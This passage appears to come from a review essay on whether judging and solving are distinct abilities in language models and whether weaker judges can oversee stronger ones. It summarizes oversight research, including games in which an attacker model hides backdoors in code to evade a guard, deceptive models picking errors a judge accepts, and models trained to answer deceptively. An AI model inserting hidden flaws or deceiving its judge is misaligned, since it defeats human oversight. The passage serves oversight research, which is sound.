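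The model's solving accuracy barely changed, going from 77 to 78 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 66 to 68 percent on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each problem 15 times, so chance could easily produce changes this small. This result is half of a double dissociation. Garg and colleagues did not train a comparison model on solving alone to test whether its judging would stay the same.

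The verifier could also help with answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family. Its written feedback was less useful. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, used the feedback to write a final answer, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 65 to 71 percent, but Qwen3-8B improved by only one point. The study provides little evidence about transfer to new subjects, because training covered both subjects tested, mathematics and programming.

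### Gains on one benchmark and losses on others

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, treated judging as part of a model's general ability and measured how training a model to judge affects its other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-32B first to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgments and then, with DPO, on cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently. The judge scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, compared with 87.0 percent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the developer's own instruction-following version. The two models' averages on seven general benchmarks were almost equal, at 83.4 for the judge and 83.1 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

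Yu and colleagues conclude that judge training improves general ability, but their comparison can't establish this. They started from the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and about a fifth of their training data was ordinary conversation. They therefore compared two ways of further training the same base model, and they didn't report its scores on the general benchmarks beforehand. They also applied DPO directly to the Instruct version, and the resulting model scored 91.8 percent on RewardBench. That is a cleaner before-and-after comparison, but they tested this model only on RewardBench.

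Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, tested the same judge on more benchmarks, alongside a judge of their own that they had trained from the Instruct version:

| Benchmark | Type | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yu and colleagues' judge | CompassJudger-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Judging | 85.6 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| JudgeBench | Judging | 59.8 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| RMB | Judging | 75.0 | 73.7 | 73.0 |
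| JudgerBenchV2 | Judging | 63.0 | 56.4 | 62.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Solving | 68.9 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Solving | 42.9 | 42.9 | 50.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solving | 30.5 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| IFEval | Solving | 79.9 | 62.9 | 79.5 |

Both judges seem to have improved greatly on RewardBench, but Yu and colleagues' judge gained less than one point on average across all four judging benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues think many judge models overfit to RewardBench, which would explain this pattern. They had a competing judge to promote, and they built JudgerBenchV2, which scores judges against the majority verdict of three other language models. But their own judge also failed to improve on RMB and JudgerBenchV2.

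The solving results are just as uneven. Yu and colleagues' judge scored 17 points lower on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while CompassJudger-2, which was also trained on general instruction data, did about as well as the Instruct version. The loss therefore seems to come from the choice of training data, not from a conflict between judging and solving.

### Learning the format

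Changing the format of a judging task while keeping the subject the same can help separate judging skill from familiarity with the format. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images, then tested them on choosing the better of two images by the same criteria. A judge trained by supervised fine-tuning struggled with the new format. One that was trained by reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning adapted much better, scoring 82 percent on judging image safety but only 61 percent on judging whether an image matched its description. Some judge training therefore teaches a skill that carries over to a new format, but whether it has done so can't be inferred from improvement in the original format alone.

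Judging accuracy can rise even without any training. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, changed only how they read a judge's scores. A judge usually reports its single most probable score. Suppose it gives one solution a 60 percent chance of deserving 14 and a 40 percent chance of 15, and another a 60 percent chance of 14 and a 40 percent chance of 13. The most probable score is 14 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 14.4 and 13.6. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, using the averages raised accuracy on pairs of command-line solutions from 73.1 to 77.5 percent. The model was the same in both cases, so a gain of four or five points after judge training could also come partly from scores that better reflect judgments the model could already make.

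*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FARE, a pair of judge models. FARE is a stronger candidate for a broad skill because its 2.5 million training examples cover five tasks: comparing two answers, finding wrong steps, checking an answer with a reference, checking one without a reference, and rating an answer from 1 to 5. For each example, the model wrote four judgments. The researchers kept one that reached the right verdict, discarded the example if none did, and trained the model on the judgments they kept. They repeated this with new examples as the model improved.

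| Benchmark | What the judge does | 8B before | FARE-8B | 20B before | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Picks the correct answer | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RM-Bench | Resists misleading style | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call | Compares uses of software tools | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench | Finds wrong steps in mathematics | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
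| VerifyBench-Hard | Checks answers against a reference | 72.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

Judging improved on every benchmark, but the largest gains came where the training data most closely resembled the test. The step-by-step examples were all mathematical, like those in ProcessBench, and the researchers made the tool-use examples by inserting errors into correct ones. The gains of 5 to 7 points on JudgeBench are probably a better measure of how much the training improved general judging skill.

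The ordinary Qwen3-8B comes from the same base model as FARE-8B but had its developer's general training instead. It scored 79.9 percent on RM-Bench, slightly above FARE-8B. It scored 56.7 percent at finding wrong steps, clearly below FARE-8B but well above FARE-8B's starting point. General training can therefore produce a good deal of judging skill too.

FARE-20B also did about 12 points better than its starting model at evaluating test cases for code, so some of its skill carried over to a specialized task. Xu and colleagues' main results show that judging can be trained, but they don't include solving scores for the FARE models, so it's unclear whether solving stayed the same.

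Smaller judges trained on narrower tasks can transfer badly to other tasks. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to judge descriptions of charts. The model improved on charts but became significantly worse at judging captions for images of molecules.

### Newer models and unseen questions

A judge often has to assess answers from models that did not exist when it was trained. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two groups of models. The weaker, mostly older group solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, and the stronger group solved 42 to 50 percent. Each judging item paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model. The researchers trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, by three methods.

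All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This can't be only because stronger models' answers are harder to judge, since eight of the nine judges trained on those answers did better on them than on the weaker models' answers. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on which models' answers it was trained on. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with little loss of accuracy on the weaker models' answers.

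Unseen questions caused larger losses. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on them than on questions from their training, and accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. The answers were new in both cases, so the judges could not simply have memorized verdicts. They had probably learned which answers to the training questions were right. If so, part of the improvement in judging came from knowledge that would also help a model solve those questions. Singh and colleagues did not test whether the judges also got better at solving them.

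### When the training is on solving

The most direct comparison trains copies of the same models on each role. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy of each model earned rewards for correct solutions, and the other for correct verdicts on its own solutions. They then tested solving on six benchmarks and judging on another model's solutions:

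| Qwen2.5 model | Solving after solve training | Solving after judge training | Judging before training | Judging after solve training | Judging after judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Solve training left judging almost unchanged in the smallest model and made it worse in the middle one, but in the largest, the 7B model, it improved judging nearly as much as judge training did. Judge training's advantage over solve training was 16 points in the smallest model, 11 in the middle one and less than 1 in the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the paper's general claim that learning to solve doesn't improve judging fits the 7B result poorly.

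Another possible, simpler explanation for the smallest model's result is that solve training hardly improved its solving, so there was little improvement to carry over to judging. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 23.1 percent before solve training and 23.4 percent after. Accuracy on single attempts may have risen more, since training can make a model give its most common answer more consistently.

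Judge training, by contrast, produced about as much solving ability as solve training did. Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, found the same with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model. The other tasks in their results cover science, programming, instruction following, general knowledge and logic puzzles:

| Training | Solving mathematics | Solving other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.0 | 74.5 |
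| Judging only | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Solving only | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 78.1 |

Training on judging alone improved mathematical performance almost as much as training on solving alone. Training on both did better than either, using the same total number of steps as solving alone. This suggests that the two teach partly different things. Duo and colleagues did not report judging accuracy, so their experiment shows only that training on judging affects solving.

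Training a model to judge might also improve its solving. A label marking a proposed answer of 12 as correct also reveals the solution, and a judge that reasons before its verdict may practice solving the problem. Judge training may also teach models to catch their own mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partly finished solutions and asked models to continue them. The judge-trained model recovered more often than the solve-trained one. Similarly, *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a model to improve its solutions after feedback from a verifier. On hard problems, its accuracy on first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent.

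*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that reasoning training reduced how much models gained from verifying their own answers, but increased how much they gained from verifying answers from other model families. The gain from self-verification may have shrunk partly because the trained models made fewer mistakes when solving, which left fewer to catch.

### A one-way separation

None of these experiments produced a double dissociation, in which one kind of training improves only judging and another improves only solving. Garg and colleagues improved judging while solving stayed level. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that judge training improved or preserved solving, while solve training failed to improve judging in two small models. Combining the first result with the small-model result would not be a fair test because they come from different models, especially since the small-model result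 did not hold in the 7B model.

The results fit better with the view that judging includes much of solving and adds to it. A judge often needs to work out the answer, but it also has to decide when to check, compare its result with the proposed answer, and set a sensible threshold for accepting it. Judge training covers all of these steps, while solve training may cover only the first. This would explain why judge training often helps solving, and why S2J's training on correct solutions alone could make judging worse.

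It also means that training can separate judging from solving only in a limited sense. Developers can improve a model's judging without making it worse at solving, and they can't assume that a better solver will be a better judge. There is much less evidence that they can make a model a better judge of unfamiliar questions without also improving its ability to solve them. Testing that would require training separate copies of a much larger model to judge and to solve, then measuring their judging on new questions, in a new format and on answers from other model families.

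## What the answer implies for weaker judges

Scalable oversight looks hopeless if evaluation is only general capability in another role. The argument against it goes like this:

1. Oversight requires accurate judgments of a stronger model's work.
2. Judging is general capability in another role.
3. A weaker model has less general capability than a stronger one.
4. Therefore a weaker model's oversight of a stronger one fails.

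The conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true, because a weaker model may still be capable enough to check a stronger model's work. Whether it is depends on how accurate the judgments need to be and how judging improves with general capability.

### How accurate a judge needs to be

A judge can be useful even if it misses many errors, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose someone asks a generator for new answers until the judge accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is right is:

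p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of the generator's answers that are right, TPR is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* subtracts p from this figure to get the verifier gain, the improvement that the judge brings. In an invented example, all figures are percentages except the gain, which is in points:

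| Generator's answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 50 | 73 | 13 |
| 80 | 90 | 50 | 88 | 8 |
| 80 | 90 | 70 | 84 | 4 |

In the first row, the judge accepts 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of every 100. It misses half the errors but still raises accuracy by 13 points. With the stronger generator in the last row, the gain falls to 4 points. About half of this drop is because the stronger generator makes fewer errors, and the other half is because its errors are harder to catch.

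A smaller gain isn't always a worse outcome. Only 14 wrong answers in 100 get past the judge in the last row, compared with 20 in the first. That is reassuring if the errors are unintentional, but a deceptive model could choose errors that the judge tends to accept. If the judge then accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, the gain would be negative, and using the judge would be worse than not using it.

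The judge also doesn't have to reach the required accuracy alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. These people did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Oversight therefore requires the judge to be accurate with help, which may come from the models being supervised.

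### Why a single factor does not settle the matter

Even if factor analysis eventually finds a single ability behind solving and judging, it won't show how well models do either, because correlations don't measure level. Judging has to keep up with solving, and it might start from a higher level or improve at a different rate.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both possibilities. They treat oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and an attacker, which tries to get away with it. Each model has a separate rating in each role, on the Elo scale that chess uses:

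chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

They then plot these ratings against a general rating from Chatbot Arena. They expect each curve to be flat while models are too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off when more capability no longer helps.

This invented example shows why the lines matter. The guard's general rating is always 400 points below the attacker's. In both roles, a model's rating is 0 at a general rating of 1000 and rises one point for each point of general rating, except where the table gives a difference.

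| Difference between the roles | Guard at 1000, attacker at 1400 | Guard at 1800, attacker at 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| Guarding starts 600 points higher | 76 percent | 76 percent |
| Attacking improves half as fast | 24 percent | 76 percent |
| Guarding improves half as fast | 9 percent | 1 percent |

Each percentage is the guard's chance of winning. In every row, models' ratings as guards correlate perfectly with their general ratings, so there is only one ability. Even so, the weaker guard wins most games in some rows and almost none in others. The pessimistic argument depends on the assumption that performance in both roles starts at the same level and improves at the same rate.

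One of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied is close to ordinary judging. The attacker inserts a hidden flaw, or backdoor, into a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on an input the attacker chooses. The guard then inspects the code. Guards started at a higher level but improved little as models became more capable, while attackers improved steeply.

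The steep line for this game mostly reflects coding ability, though it looks like the worst case for oversight. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the guard. The backdoors were also often obvious to people, so a harder version of the game might give a different result.

Engels and colleagues also consider chains of supervisors, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, their fitted lines imply a 10 percent chance of success in the code game, even with the best number of steps. This seems pessimistic compared with the games they ran, in which even the strongest attackers didn't win much more than half the time against the weakest guards.

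The starting level probably depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that test knowledge. A weak judge can check a completed Sudoku as well as a strong one because the procedure is simple, but checking a fact usually requires much the same knowledge as stating it.

### Judging the work of stronger models

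*Variation in Verification* provides the most direct evidence on weaker judges. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, attempted more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, exam knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all 15. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

Overall, better solvers were better judges, and the relation was close to a straight line. It looked quite different when they separated the problems by difficulty:

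| Problems | Average success rate | How judging accuracy changes as solving ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 to 30 percent | Levels off at about 65 percent in mathematics and stays flat in the other subjects |
| Medium | 40 to 50 percent | Rises steadily, with correlations above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80 to 90 percent | Rises steadily, then sharply among the best solvers |

These are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 50 percent. The results for medium problems support the premise that judging is an application of general capability. The results for hard problems are more worrying for oversight, but they don't fit the pessimistic argument very well. If judges failed on hard problems because they were weaker than the generator, stronger judges should have done clearly better.

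Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which goes wrong when the problem is too hard for them. On the hardest problems, the judge's own solution contained an error in 39 percent of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. This fits the idea that judging often involves solving the problem again.

Problem difficulty mainly affected how often judges recognized right answers. How often they caught wrong answers depended more on which model had written the answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker generators tend to contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see. A strong generator may make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the rest of the solution looks sound.

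This is the strongest evidence for the pessimistic conclusion. Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain it, because difficulty had no consistent effect on how often judges caught errors. The drop from 68 to 17 percent may overstate the effect, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share mistakes. But nearly all the judges showed the same general pattern.

A stronger judge may not solve the problem. GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when the generator was strong or the problems were very hard, and neither judge raised accuracy much in those cases. A weaker judge's disadvantage is therefore smallest where oversight is most difficult, but only because the stronger judge fails there too.

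A weaker model has less general capability by definition, but as a judge it can have other advantages, such as being able to run a program, read a source document or consult a reference solution. The S2J judges, for instance, differed little once they had the correct answer. Giving a judge better information may improve oversight more than making it more capable.

### What a separate ability would have to do

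If judging were a separate ability, a weak solver could be an excellent judge. Such a judge would help with oversight only if it could judge well on problems it couldn't solve.

A judging score doesn't show whether a model can judge answers to questions it can't solve. In the earlier linked and unlinked patterns, the judge gave 80 correct verdicts out of 100 either way, and these would count as the same score in a factor analysis. But to supervise a model that can solve all 100 questions, the judge needs to judge well on the 40 it couldn't solve, and in the linked pattern it only guessed on those.

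A judging factor could easily consist of skill that doesn't help a model judge work it can't understand. If the factor reflected only a habit of checking answers, for example, it wouldn't help a model find a mistake in a proof that the model couldn't follow.

Factual recognition is more promising, since GPT 5.4 could recognize some basketball scores that it couldn't produce. To test this directly, researchers could find questions that each judge fails repeatedly, then give it equal numbers of right and wrong answers to those questions, all from a stronger model. If some judges consistently did better than others of similar general capability, they would have the kind of separate ability needed for oversight.

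### Debate with a weaker judge

Debate is meant to make the judge's task easier. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge reads the exchange and chooses between them. A weak judge may be able to see a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out, even if it wouldn't have found the flaw alone. In terms of the lines above, debate would, if it works, raise the starting level of judging.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine sets of two-option questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question the model. They also had each judge answer without help.

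Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so this is a low bar. The comparison with unaided judges is more informative. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions without this difference in information, the results were mixed:

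| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

So debate was fairly good at passing on information but much less good at making up for weaker reasoning. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, which would mean a judge needs some minimum capability before debate can help. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions.

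The most encouraging result came from a version in which the stronger model chose which answer to defend. Judges noticed wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, though they did somewhat worse in debate when the model chose correctly. This may be a good tradeoff for oversight, because a supervisor that is easily persuaded will reward a stronger model for its mistakes.

Engels and colleagues later tested debate with a wider range of judges. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. This is the right pattern for oversight, but the advantage was very small. For a gap of 400 points, their fitted lines imply a 51.7 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. On another dataset, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones.

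Both studies only prompted models to debate, while the original proposal was to train them by rewarding the winner. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn that this training could encourage a model to argue for the wrong answer. The model may recognize the right answer from patterns that it can't put into words, while another answer is easier to defend. Researchers are still changing the rules of debate, and LessWrong's index of posts on *Scalable Oversight* lists a new protocol from June 2025 called prover-estimator debate.

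### Mistakes that judges share

A judge capable enough to catch an error can still miss it if it makes the same mistake as the model it is judging. This risk is separate from the question of whether evaluation and generation are distinct abilities, because it depends on which errors the two models make, not how many.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

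Some of this agreement may not reflect shared mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both choose the right answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which can lead two models to choose the same one. Still, a judge that chooses the same wrong option as the generator will approve it, whatever the reason they agree.

The effect on oversight can be large. Suppose a generator answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. The judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It knows the answer to 58 of those 80 questions and to 2 of the 20 that the generator gets wrong. On the other 18, both models are wrong:

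| How often their wrong answers match | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 percent (chance) | 58 | 6 | 91 percent |
| 60 percent | 58 | 11 | 84 percent |

The judge's own accuracy is 60 percent in both rows, but its gain falls from 11 points to 4.

Kim and colleagues simulated judges of this kind by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A supervisor that judged this way could not reward a stronger model for outperforming it. Lin and colleagues found that real judges compare answers with their own less consistently, so they may do better.

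*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a more detailed measure of similarity that also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. It too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favor models similar to themselves.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* examined judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the generator's. Judges that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

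A judge from a different family is therefore usually the better choice. But if the most accurate models increasingly make the same mistakes, this precaution will become less effective as models improve.

### Combining weak verifiers

Several weak judges together may screen out wrong answers better than one. Suppose three judges each accept 90 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, as in the first acceptance example, and an answer must pass all three. If their errors are independent, 73 percent of right answers pass but only 12.5 percent of wrong ones do. With the generator that is right 60 percent of the time, 90 percent of accepted answers are then right, compared with 73 percent for one judge. If all three judges make identical errors, the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 73 percent.

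*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more refined method, Weaver, that gives more weight to better verifiers. It estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree, using correct labels for only 1 percent of the data. The reasoning resembles Spearman's. If verifiers agree only because they all respond to whether an answer is right, each one's accuracy can be estimated from their rates of agreement, just as the loadings of tests can be estimated from the correlations between them.

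Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver used 33 verifiers to choose one. These are the average results on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and exam knowledge:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| A single answer | 68.4 percent |
| The most common of 100 answers | 72.2 percent |
| The answer that Weaver chose | 87.7 percent |
| A perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9 percent |

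This is a large improvement, but it isn't a clear case of weak models supervising a strong one, because the largest verifiers had 72 billion parameters, about the same size as the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a verifier with 400 million parameters that kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy. But it had learned from the larger verifiers' combined scores on the same benchmark, so it doesn't show that a small model could have judged these answers by itself.

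Shared errors also limit the method. Weaver assumes that verifiers' errors are independent, given whether the answer is right. If two verifiers often make the same mistake, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped less and less, and attribute this partly to shared biases on hard questions.

### Scoring answers without judging them

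Peer prediction challenges the premise that oversight requires accurate judgments at all. Economists developed it to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A small model, the expert, then estimates how probable one model's answer is, both before and after it sees another's:

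score = log P(answer B, given answer A) − log P(answer B)

If answer A raises the probability the expert assigns to answer B from 20 to 40 percent, the model that wrote A scores log 2, or about 0.69. If A lowers it from 20 to 10 percent, the model scores −0.69. The expert only has to predict text, not identify the right answer. Honest, informative answers should usually make other models' answers easier to predict.

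Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

The contrast was greater when the scores were used to tell honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, including at gaps of more than 100 times. If this holds up, a supervisor's weakness matters much less than the pessimistic argument implies.

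The method has a different weakness in that it may reward false answers when models deceive together or share a mistake. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each model if the others are honest and they all start from the same beliefs. The result holds approximately if there are instead many models with varied beliefs. The proof doesn't cover models that deceive together, and only one of the four models in the training experiment was instructed to deceive. Even if no model intends to deceive, when most believe the same falsehood, a model that repeats it will help the expert predict the others' answers and so earn a high score.

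### Testing judges on known flaws

Researchers can test whether a judge is good enough by giving it work with flaws that experts have already identified. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics and related subjects, science, programming, and the invented language Lojban. A judge decides whether a solution is correct and then says what is wrong with it.

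Judging whether a solution is correct and identifying its error are different skills, or at least a model can be better at one than the other. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. If a judge rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason, most benchmarks still count its verdict as correct, but the judge might well miss the same flaw elsewhere. For oversight, a judge's ability to identify errors is probably a better guide to its reliability than the accuracy of its verdicts.

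The datasets can also be used to test a protocol with a weak judge, a stronger model under supervision, and experts who know the truth. Their main limitation is that many of the flaws came from prompting GPT-4 to corrupt a correct solution, and a model trying to avoid detection might make quite different errors. By 2025 the best models also matched or exceeded the estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets, with Lojban the clear exception. Experts are an imperfect standard too, since clinicians identified the same error as the reference experts on the medical questions only 34 percent of the time.

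### Choosing a judge

If a single factor underlies both evaluation and generation, the best judge is normally the most capable model that the supervisor can trust, and a separate judging benchmark adds little to the choice. The supervisor still needs the benchmark to measure how many of the stronger model's wrong answers the judge accepts. If it accepts too many, looking for a better judge of the same general capability won't help. The supervisor can instead give the judge references and tools, set tasks that are easier to check, or use a protocol that depends less on the judge.

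If solving and judging are two correlated factors, it becomes worthwhile to search among weaker models. How worthwhile depends on the correlation. Suppose both abilities follow a normal distribution across models, and a candidate is average at solving while the model under supervision is one standard deviation better. The candidate's chance of judging as well as one would expect of the stronger model is:

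| Correlation between solving and judging | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 in 850 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 4 |

Liu and colleagues' scores give estimates of 0.95 and 0.75, depending on which models are included, so the data can't yet show whether such a search would nearly always fail or would succeed fairly often.

If evaluation and generation have a bifactor structure, a supervisor choosing a judge should look first at general capability and then at the narrower judging factor. Among models of similar general capability, the natural choice is the one with the highest score on the judging factor. A developer could also train a model specifically to judge. The supervisor should then test the judge on problems it can't solve itself, since a high score on the judging factor may come entirely from problems it can solve.

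Judging could also divide into several narrow abilities, as Guilford's evaluation tests did. In that case no single judge would be best at all of them, and the supervisor should choose one for each kind of error. Li and colleagues found a trade-off between spotting omissions and spotting fabricated facts. If it is real, a medical summary might need one judge to look for missing warnings and another for invented findings.
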